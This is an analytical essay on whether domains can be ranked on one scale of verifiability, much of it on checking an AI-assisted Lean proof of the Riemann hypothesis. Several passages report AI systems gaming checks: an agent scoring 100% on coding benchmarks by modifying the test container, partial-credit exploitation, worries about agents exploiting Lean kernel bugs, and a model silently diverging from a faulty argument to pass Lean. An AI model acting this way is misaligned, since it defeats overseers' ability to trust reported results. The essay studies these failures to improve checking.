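# Can domains be ranked on one scale of verifiability?

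## What verifiability means and what a single ordering would require

In research on artificial intelligence, verifiability is how easily a person or a program can find out whether an answer is right. People often picture it as a line that runs from formal proof, which is mathematics written in a language so exact that a computer can check each step, to open judgment, such as the worth of a novel, the wisdom of a company's strategy or the importance of a research finding. Code and games usually sit close to formal proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five domains that are easy to verify, with a checker for each: algebra software or a proof assistant for mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checking for formal logic, a database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for games. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues,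 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same picture in other terms. It takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike a spectrum that runs from "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree, to "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may differ.

A single scale of verifiability appeals to people in AI because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. If a program can do the scoring, a developer can run millions of attempts without human judges. Otherwise, the developer has to pay people to compare answers or train a second model to imitate their preferences, and that model makes its own mistakes.

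The other reason is supervision. A client who can check the work does not have to trust the worker, whether the worker is a plumber or an AI system. So a task's place on the line seems to indicate both how readily AI will learn it and how safely people can hand it over.

### Domains and claims

A *domain* is a field of work whose outputs someone might want to check, such as mathematics or chess. A *claim* is the particular thing being checked, and a *check* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Claims in the same domain can differ in how easy they are to check. In chess, looking at the final position is enough to confirm that White won, but not that White's twentieth move was the best one available. In programming, most engineers can confirm a bug once a colleague has pointed to the faulty line. Confirming that a program has no bugs is much harder, because the claim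 covers every input the program will ever receive.

Claims in mathematics vary in the same way. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, observed that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A competition problem may take hours to solve, but anyone can mark an answer at once with a key that somebody has already prepared. A ranking of domains therefore needs a rule for picking the claim that represents each domain, and people who rank domains seldom give one.

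### Seven dimensions

A check is *sound* to the extent that it rejects wrong outputs, so a marking program that gives credit for 7 × 8 = 54 is unsound. It is *complete* to the extent that it accepts right outputs, so a marking program that expects 0.5 and refuses 1/2 is incomplete. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) requires both in its definition of a verifiable domain, which must have a procedure that always finishes and returns 1 if and only if the proposed solution is valid. The paper's special case is theorem proving with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Most of what people call verification is either not fully sound or not fully complete.

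Software benchmarks have fallen short on both soundness and completeness. SWE-bench gives AI systems repair jobs from real software projects and runs tests on the result. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for a completeness problem: their tests could reject valid solutions. The screening produced a cleaner set of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of those still had unsound tests that accepted wrong repairs. Zhang and colleagues also had AI agents write checks, and found that the finished checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Which kind of error is worse depends on the user. A developer who trains on an incomplete check throws away good attempts, while one who trains on an unsound check teaches the model to make bad ones.

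*Coverage* is the share of what people care about that a check examines. A spelling checker can be right about every word in a condolence letter without assessing its tact. Automatic scores usually have this limitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that they capture a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models after their initial phase, rates the gap between score and goal as low for competition mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with the known one, and high for filling in web forms. A program can also inspect the finished form, but developers often add partial credit for intermediate steps, and a model can learn to collect that credit instead of completing the form correctly. Both domains count as "verifiable"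 in the sense that scoring takes little effort and can be repeated.

Coverage and soundness are easy to confuse because the same shortcoming can be a failure of either one, depending on the claim. Suppose an engineer runs forty tests on a program. The tests are a sound check of the claim "this program passes these forty tests", but an unsound check of the claim "this program works", since they try only forty of possibly many millions of inputs. When programmers say that "tests are incomplete", they usually mean that coverage is partial, not that the tests reject good programs.

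*Delay* is the time that must pass before a check can give its answer, however much anyone spends. A forecast of next year's election has a delay of about a year. *Checking cost* is the labour, computing or money that one check takes. As Wei notes, fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, but ten fact-checkers would finish sooner than one. His example of a diet of only bison and broccoli involves both, because researchers would have to pay for a large trial and then wait years for the participants' health to change.

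Much of the work of checking can also be done in advance, which Wei calls front-loading. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, each later check takes almost no effort. Any figure for the effort of checking is therefore ambiguous unless we know how many outputs will share that preparation.

*Agreement* is how often competent judges, working separately, give the same verdict. Two editors may disagree about whether to publish the same short story. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats such disagreement as a barrier that no better check can remove. It sorts tasks into fully verifiable ones, "ideally verifiable" ones, which a checker could settle if it had some missing context, and unverifiable ones. It proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on tasks where some disagreement would remain whatever context one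 supplied. Such a verifier always returns the same verdict for the same input and output, but the acceptable answer varies with something outside the input. Having many acceptable answers is not itself a problem, since a checker can accept all of them.

High agreement does not guarantee soundness. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until experiment and then special relativity led them to abandon it. They therefore add a second axis to the crisp–fuzzy line, for whether human judgment of the task is systematically flawed. People are good at telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the task is fuzzy because nobody can write down the exact criteria. They are bad at another fuzzy task, drawing the right conclusion from a body of correlated evidence.

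*Openness*, the last dimension, is how many people have the skill, access and equipment to run the check. Anyone with a newspaper can look up who won an election, while only a team with a particle accelerator can repeat a collision experiment. Discussions of AI training tend to omit openness because a developer needs only one working checker. It matters much more to an outsider who has to take the developer's word.

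The seven properties are not independent. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks for robots, traces several of them to the choice of who or what supplies the judgment. That choice determines how much the check costs, how often anyone can use it and how much one can conclude from its score.

### Who produces the answer

All these properties can change with the producer. An honest producer tries to get the answer right and submits the result. An *optimizing producer* searches for outputs that the check will accept, whether or not they are right. Suppose a check accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. An honest producer's mistake will pass 1% of the time. If an optimizing producer tries 500 different wrong answers on the same check, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 99%.

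This can happen without dishonesty, since reinforcement learning is itself a search for outputs that score well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when people train AI systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends automatic checks because they have no learned scoring model to exploit. The one failure it acknowledges is a solution that passes without being correct, but that is a large exception. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks yet scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other coding benchmarks. The official checker ran its tests in a container (a sealed-off software environment) that the AI agent could modify, and it accepted whatever results the tests produced.

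A check's error rate on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of its soundness under pressure. *No Free Checker* proposes two ways to measure the difference. One is to compare the check's error rates on a system's attempts before and after training, and to treat the rise as the damage done by optimization. The other is to search for inputs that the check wrongly accepts, which robotics researchers had not yet tried on a learned checker when the survey appeared in September 2026.

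A task can also look unverifiable just because the producer is weak. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to twelve models from three years of AI development. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct result, so a check had no partial success to score.

### Two lists that turn into one quantity

Two short essays from 2025 did much to spread the idea that verifiability predicts what AI will learn. Wei's essay states a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be verified in a few seconds, many solutions can be verified at the same time, the result tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible, and many solutions to one problem are easy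 to rank.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (November 2025) that older software automated whatever a programmer could specify, while neural networks automate whatever someone can verify. He says this requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

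These lists overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Only Karpathy's third property concerns the check itself, and the other two concern how easily a model can practise. Wei's first property is agreement. His second and third mix delay with the effort of checking, and his fourth, which is about noise, covers soundness, completeness and coverage together. Neither list includes openness.

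Yet both treat verifiability as a single quantity. Wei's law needs one because it states a proportion, which can't hold for a list of separate properties. Karpathy writes that "the more a task/job is verifiable", the more amenable it is to automation. His examples of verifiable tasks show what a single quantity leaves out. Alongside mathematics and code, he lists the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can measure viewing time exactly, but that measurement doesn't show whether the viewing did anyone any good. The example would therefore rank near the top for low cost and short delay, and near the bottom for coverage.

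*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) follows Karpathy but goes further, expressing verifiability as a number *v* between 0 and 1 for the degree to which a machine can check correctness. The paper gives a low *v* to both standard reports and product strategy, although a manager can review a standard report in a few minutes and a product strategy can't be judged until the market responds. A low *v* can therefore mean either a short review or a long delay.

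Wei's evidence for the law cannot show whether one quantity is enough to describe verifiability, even if the law predicts AI progress well. He notes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. The properties nearly always occur together in these tasks because people selected the tasks for having all of them. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, describes how fuzzy tasks are left out of benchmarks because they are hard to grade. Testing whether the properties can occur separately requires looking at tasks that were not selected for having all of them.

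Some writers think verifiability is not a single quantity. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argues that "hard to verify" is not a natural kind. The contributor compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the non-ravens have nothing in common beyond not being ravens. One reader replied that tasks that can be checked, but only with a lot of resources, belong in a separate class because AI will probably automate them much sooner than the others. If the reader is right, a forecaster who groups all these tasks as "hard to verify" would miss a difference that affects when they are automated.

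*Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks whose goals are clear but whose success is hard to establish. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds tasks that are unsafe to verify. The direct way to learn whether a method keeps a superintelligent system under control is to build the system and watch, but if the method fails, the test itself causes a disaster. This kind of difficulty doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven dimensions, though it comes closest to checking cost if cost can include harm.

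### What a single ordering would require

One check *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If one check dominates the other in every pair from a set, the whole set can be put in a single order without deciding which dimension matters most. This fails if the set contains a *crossing pair*, two checks that each beat the other on some dimension, so that neither dominates.

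Suppose checks are scored from 1 to 3 on just soundness and speed, where speed means a short delay. A resolved forecast, one whose event has happened or failed to happen, gets 3 for soundness and 1 for speed. A software test suite, as a check on whether the program works, gets 1 and 3. A stranger's guess about the program might get 1 and 1. The test suite dominates the guess because it is equally sound and faster, and the forecast dominates the guess because it is sounder and equally fast. The forecast and the test suite cross, because the forecast is sounder but the test suite is faster.

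Ranking the checks requires a *single index*, a weighted sum of each check's scores. Let *w* be the weight on soundness and 1 − *w* the weight on speed. The forecast then scores 3*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*, and the test suite scores *w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is one half.

| Weight on soundness | Resolved forecast | Test suite | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
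| 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Test suite |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Resolved forecast |

The forecast ranks first if soundness gets a weight above one half, and the tests rank first if the weight is below one half. The properties of forecasts and tests don't determine the weight. An engineer who needs ten thousand verdicts by tonight and a historian who needs one reliable verdict will choose different weights, and neither is wrong. The scores are also a choice. Scoring the forecast 5 for soundness rather than 3 would move the tie from a weight of one half to one third. The guess stays last for every weight strictly between 0 and 1.

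If two checks differ on all seven dimensions and a coin toss decides which is ahead on each, one check dominates only when all seven tosses fall the same way. That happens for one pair in 64, and the other 63 pairs cross. Real dimensions don't behave like coin tosses, though. If checks that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the rest, dominance will be far more common and an index will lose less information.

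There is some evidence that they do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to measure how feasible it is to train AI on each of 17,951 work tasks from a database of American occupations. A language model first gave a zero to tasks that require a body, then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. One dimension runs from deterministic checks, such as whether code compiles, to contested professional judgment, such as whether psychotherapy worked. Others include how easily software can simulate the setting, how soon and how often feedback arrives, and whether a program can reach the necessary tools. The index is the unweighted average of the eight scores, rescaled to 0–100.

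Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink then looked for the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between tasks. It accounted for 69% of the total, and all eight dimensions contributed to it in the same direction, which supports a single scale. Tool access, however, was almost uncorrelated with the verification score (0.03). The 69% may also overstate how well a single scale fits, because one model gave all eight scores for a task in a single answer, and its general impression of the task could have made them more alike. Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations above 0.96, so the choice of scorer matters little, but all three rankings used the same equal weights.

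Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend those weights by arguing that a perfectly verifiable task that can't be simulated is no more trainable than a perfectly simulable task that can't be verified. The argument is sound, but it fits poorly with averaging, which lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. If lacking either property is enough to block training, the lowest score would be a better guide than the mean, and the ranking of tasks would change. They already treat the need for a body as a barrier that no other score can offset.

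A single ordering of domains holds for any weights if each domain's check dominates the one below it. If instead some checks are better than others in one respect and worse in another, somebody has to supply weights and justify them by what the ordering is for. Formal proof, chess, forecasts, software tests, and judged writing and research are a fair test, because people place all five on one scale and few would hesitate much over where. The questions are whether each of these checks dominates the next and, where one doesn't, whether a person training a model and a person auditing one would choose weights that give the same order.

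## Formal proof: near-certain and quick to check, hard to understand

People usually rank formal proof as the most verifiable domain, and its most striking success so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every input at which the function equals zero has real part ½, except −2, −4, −6 and so on.

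Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published 175,187 files of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, instead of a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The files hold about 17 million lines, with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he did not publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

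One day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, announced their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathematicians could therefore be almost certain of the theorem even though nobody, including Alpöge, could explain its proof from beginning to end.

### What the kernel does

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Every statement is a type, which works like a label, and a proof of the statement is an object with that label. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an argument applies this function to a proof of A, the kernel computes the label of the result and confirms that it is B. It checks every other step the same way.

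The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system found it. Anyone relying on the proof must still trust the kernel's own code, three standard axioms (the best known is the axiom of choice), and the definitions in the theorem's statement. Most of those definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors.

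### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask before trusting Lean code, especially AI-written code, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their checklist for the Riemann hypothesis.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement is the right one. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it could pass.

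Alpöge's theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so neither he nor Claude could have tailored it to their argument. The definition fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then *s* has real part ½.

*The Twenty Lines*, an Artificial Wasteland web page that removes each clause in turn to see what changes, explains the odd-looking condition that *s* is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, because it grows without limit near that point. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false merely because of Mathlib's choice. David Loeffler's first formal version lacked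 the clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. The assigned value turned out to be about −0.977, so the clause makes no difference, and Lean can prove the two versions equivalent. Still, an expert's first attempt at a one-line statement needed review by others.

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can be difficult. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people reported within a day that the code had compiled, and all of them got the same exported proof file.

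The code must also prove the statement it appears to prove. A long program could redefine a familiar term somewhere in its thousands of files, so that a theorem with the right name means something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Another check lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which would reveal any unproved assumption. Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

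Lastly, a proof could pass by exploiting a bug in the kernel. So volunteers exported the proof as inert data, which cannot run any malicious code in the Lean files, and checked it with several kernels written by different programmers in different languages. All of them accepted it.

One part of the checking took longer than a day. Lean's official kernel had accepted all 175,187 files one at a time by the evening of the release, but according to Maier, its run over the single exported file was still going on the morning of 22 November. The joint statement of the day before had already counted the official kernel among those that had accepted the export. That run no longer mattered after 25 November, when Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized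 Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels, including two modes of the official one, accepted it after a five-hour run.

### Minutes per check

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) publicly logs the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the release. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. Repeating the full comparison requires roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Checking times depended heavily on the checker.

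| Checker | Threads (parallel streams of work) | Time on the full export |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 64 | 3 minutes 15 seconds, with about 50 GB of memory |
| nanoda | 80 | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Lean's official kernel | 1 | No verdict by 22:05 UTC that day |

Con-leche used at most about three and a half hours of processor time and nanoda at most about 37 hours, the totals if every thread was busy throughout. Either amount is cheap to rent. The official kernel takes longer to finish because it runs in a single thread, so extra processors cannot speed it up.

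These figures leave out the work of writing the formal proof. Kernels have always checked proofs quickly, but writing a formal proof took a great deal of work until AI sped it up. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, puts that project at about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by comparison, took 11 days to generate.

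The checks also showed how a kernel can fail to accept a correct proof. Older versions of con-leche and a sister program, con-ron, declined the file because they did not support one construction in it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. In each case the program reported that it had stopped, and nobody mistook this for a finding that the proof was wrong.

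### Kernel bugs and verified checkers

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in the Lean kernel and rival checkers during 2026, after years in which people had found very few that mattered for soundness. AI models had become good at finding bugs. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug because that was easier than doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an agent do this unprompted, but the worry is reasonable because training rewards whatever passes the check.

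If a proof system accepts one false statement, it can prove any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post from September 2026, describes a fault that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits found in how Lean extracts part of a text string. If a program asks for one character at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returns the whole original string. The engineers used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines.

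The exploit requires a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, which was not at fault. Lean records the reliance on the compiler as an additional axiom, so anyone who prints the axiom list sees four entries instead of three. Sutherland compiled the Riemann hypothesis proof in Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the fault, but the proof's axiom list rules out this particular exploit.

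Earlier in the summer Lean's developers repaired a soundness bug in the kernel. An axiom list would not necessarily expose such a bug. The usual protection is to run several kernels, in the hope that no two share a bug, and by December the developers had gathered 36 checkers in a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena. Breitner wanted a stronger safeguard, a checker with a proof of its own soundness.

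In July he began with a program that justified each step as it ran. It translated every Lean expression into a set. When the checker replaced one expression with another, the program had to prove that their sets were equal, and when the checker gave an expression a type, the program had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. This worked on a good part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche, the checker he had ready by November, has a soundness proof that covers every run in advance. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that this proof and the one for con-ron establish that the checkers cannot accept a false proof, relative to set theory.

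"Relative to set theory" means that the guarantee holds if the standard foundations of mathematics are consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The guarantee also depends on the program that checked the soundness proof, on a person's reading of what that proof states, and on the computer running the checker correctly. But a producer would now have to get a false proof past a verified program and several unverified ones at once. Few other checks in any domain are as hard for an optimizing producer to get around.

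### What the kernel leaves out: why the theorem holds

On the day of Alpöge's release, Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. All three relied heavily on AI and came with Lean proofs. The most digested was a result on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction. It had a proof that people could read. Next was a similar result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its strategy was broadly clear, but the paper still needed work to be properly written. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean.

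A kernel gives the same result for all three, so Tao's ordering must depend on something the kernel does not check. Mathematicians usually want to learn from a proof why a theorem is true, so that they can reuse the idea on other problems, and that is hard to do from seventeen million uncommented lines.

People have since worked out the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. First, a large body of modern number theory yields an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. Analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line would break that limit. Finally, the zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so no zeros can lie on the left either. The last two stages use familiar methods, and nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the upper limit.

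The written explanations also stop there. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not fully prove any of them. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, published a short derivation on 2 December and stated that it does not derive the arithmetic bound. Even Sernau's much shorter code is written for a machine, and while compression may help readers find the main ideas, it does not explain them.

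A readable proof can still be unreliable. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Brian Conrad, an expert in number theory, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in the argument. Mathematicians could follow Masullo's argument but not rely on it, the reverse of their position with Alpöge's proof.

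### What the kernel leaves out: whether the paper is right

Many AI-generated results come with both a paper and a Lean proof, and it is tempting to treat the second as a certificate for the first. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why this is a mistake. Their simplest example is the cubic

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this fact. It says that the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative in the relevant range.

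Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the original polynomial equals 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which makes the result obvious because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1.

Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only the successful check might well conclude that the original argument was right.

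An AI system writing a formal proof drafts it in Lean with the written argument as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the final draft proves the theorem, but not that it still follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can only succeed by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid under an external force can "blow up", meaning that an initially smooth flow breaks down in finite time. A paper and a Lean proof accompanied the announcement. The Lean theorem holds, but in at least two places its proof takes a different route from the paper.

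One of them is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of an output function in terms of the derivatives of its input. To control *m* derivatives of the output, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, and the Lean proof uses *m* + 5. The paper's lemma is therefore stronger than anything in the corresponding Lean code. The difference comes from an infinite sum over frequencies *k*, whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ with five. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so either version works. The mismatch means that no kernel has checked the paper's lemma, but in this case it does not point to an error in the paper.

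The other, deeper difference is that the paper bounds a term involving pressure with one quantity, while the Lean proof brings in a second quantity and uses a different chain of inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not reduce the paper's need for peer review, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

If the theorem is certain, a mistake in the paper hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the theorem. But it matters to other mathematicians, who will read the paper to learn the method and may cite one of its lemmas, because they then depend on passages that only people have checked. Torres notes that the Riemann hypothesis proof avoids this problem because it has no written argument to compare with the formal one.

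Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Their result applies to methods that must work for every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a careful reader from settling what one lemma means, which is how Bastounis and colleagues found the two mismatches.

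### Why somebody has to read the statement

Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement is the right one, is the only one of the four that no proof can answer. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain why in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, with an argument that goes back to the philosopher James Fetzer. Suppose we want a machine to prove that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The machine can only compare formal objects, so we must first translate Q into a formal statement S′. Now we need to know whether S′ expresses Q, which is the problem we started with. However many translations we add, somebody eventually has to read a formal sentence and judge whether it means what people had in mind. Similarly, a program can provably meet its specification without doing what its users want.

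The argument rules out a proof, but a language model can still read a formal statement and a textbook definition and give an opinion on whether they match, much as a person would. That opinion may be wrong, and mathematicians can correct it, since the question is what they meant by the conjecture.

Some formal statements take more work to read than others. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, ten results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, so a person who trusted Lean's kernel would have to read only about a quarter of one percent of the material.

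But the statements were harder to read than their size suggests. They contained 218 custom definitions where they might have used Mathlib's, and a reader had to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term. One statement about the difficulty of a cryptography problem included its own definition of a computer. OpenAI's records for the release list the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system, and no human expert, had checked the statements.

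Experts can also miss errors in a careful project. Kallel and El Louadi cite an observation that Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of spheres inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* may depend on the arrangement of spheres. The intended statement was stronger, with a single constant for all arrangements. The two statements differ only in whether the constant or the arrangement is introduced first, and a kernel accepts either one if the proof matches it.

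In October OpenAI released 722 papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or roughly one in eight, the Lean files do not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), suspects the same of the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to a title could easily have assumed that it did.

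A proof can be evidence that the formal statement it proves is right. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof exists. An error in the definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list, which would make the formal statement false, so no proof of it could pass the checker.

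That reasoning applies only to mistakes that make a statement false. If a mistake makes a statement too weak, or gives it conditions that nothing can satisfy, the proof becomes easier. An optimizing producer who writes both the statement and the proof tends to benefit from such mistakes.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten August results shows what happens when nobody reads the statement being proved. A group is a mathematical structure that describes symmetry, and every group has an associated object called its von Neumann algebra. Connes's rigidity conjecture holds that, for groups of a certain kind, the algebra determines the group. OpenAI announced a counterexample with a Lean proof.

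Within a day, as Kallel and El Louadi recount, somebody posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups did not meet the conjecture's requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates (elements that play the same role from another point of view). A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and others found an apparent mistake in its algebra. The critique also seemed to be machine-written, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. The dispute was still open on 28 August 2026, four weeks after the announcement, and appears not to have been resolved since.

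The original objection looks weak. Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean statement explicitly includes the disputed property, with the standard definition. If the kernel has accepted a proof that the groups have this property, they have it unless the kernel has a bug, and a second kernel also accepted the proof. Kallel and El Louadi still want an auditor to check whether the lemmas about the property apply to the construction in use, but that seems unnecessary. The theorem is that a counterexample exists, so any groups that satisfy the statement are enough, even if they differ from those in the paper.

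The definitions are a better place to look for a problem. The Connes statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. One of them defines another required property but considers only mathematical spaces up to a certain size. Judging whether that restriction is harmless takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean fluently. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that such a person could read the lines in an afternoon but would need days to certify them. By late August, as far as the public record showed, nobody had done it.

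They conclude more generally that AI has driven the cost of producing a certified theorem towards zero, while the number of expert hours available for reading statements stays the same. If experts have *H* hours and each statement takes *a* hours, they can read *H*/*a* statements, however many AI produces. For example, with 200 hours and 20 hours per statement, they can read ten.

The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that *a* can also be very small. Its statement used definitions that experts had agreed on years earlier, and the most famous problem in mathematics attracted plenty of volunteers. Similarly, in May 2026, five mathematicians published a readable, checked version of an OpenAI result on distances between points the day it was announced. Kallel and El Louadi's evidence comes from two cases at one company, and the shortage they describe is probably worst for specialised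 results that need new definitions.

### Rating the two checks

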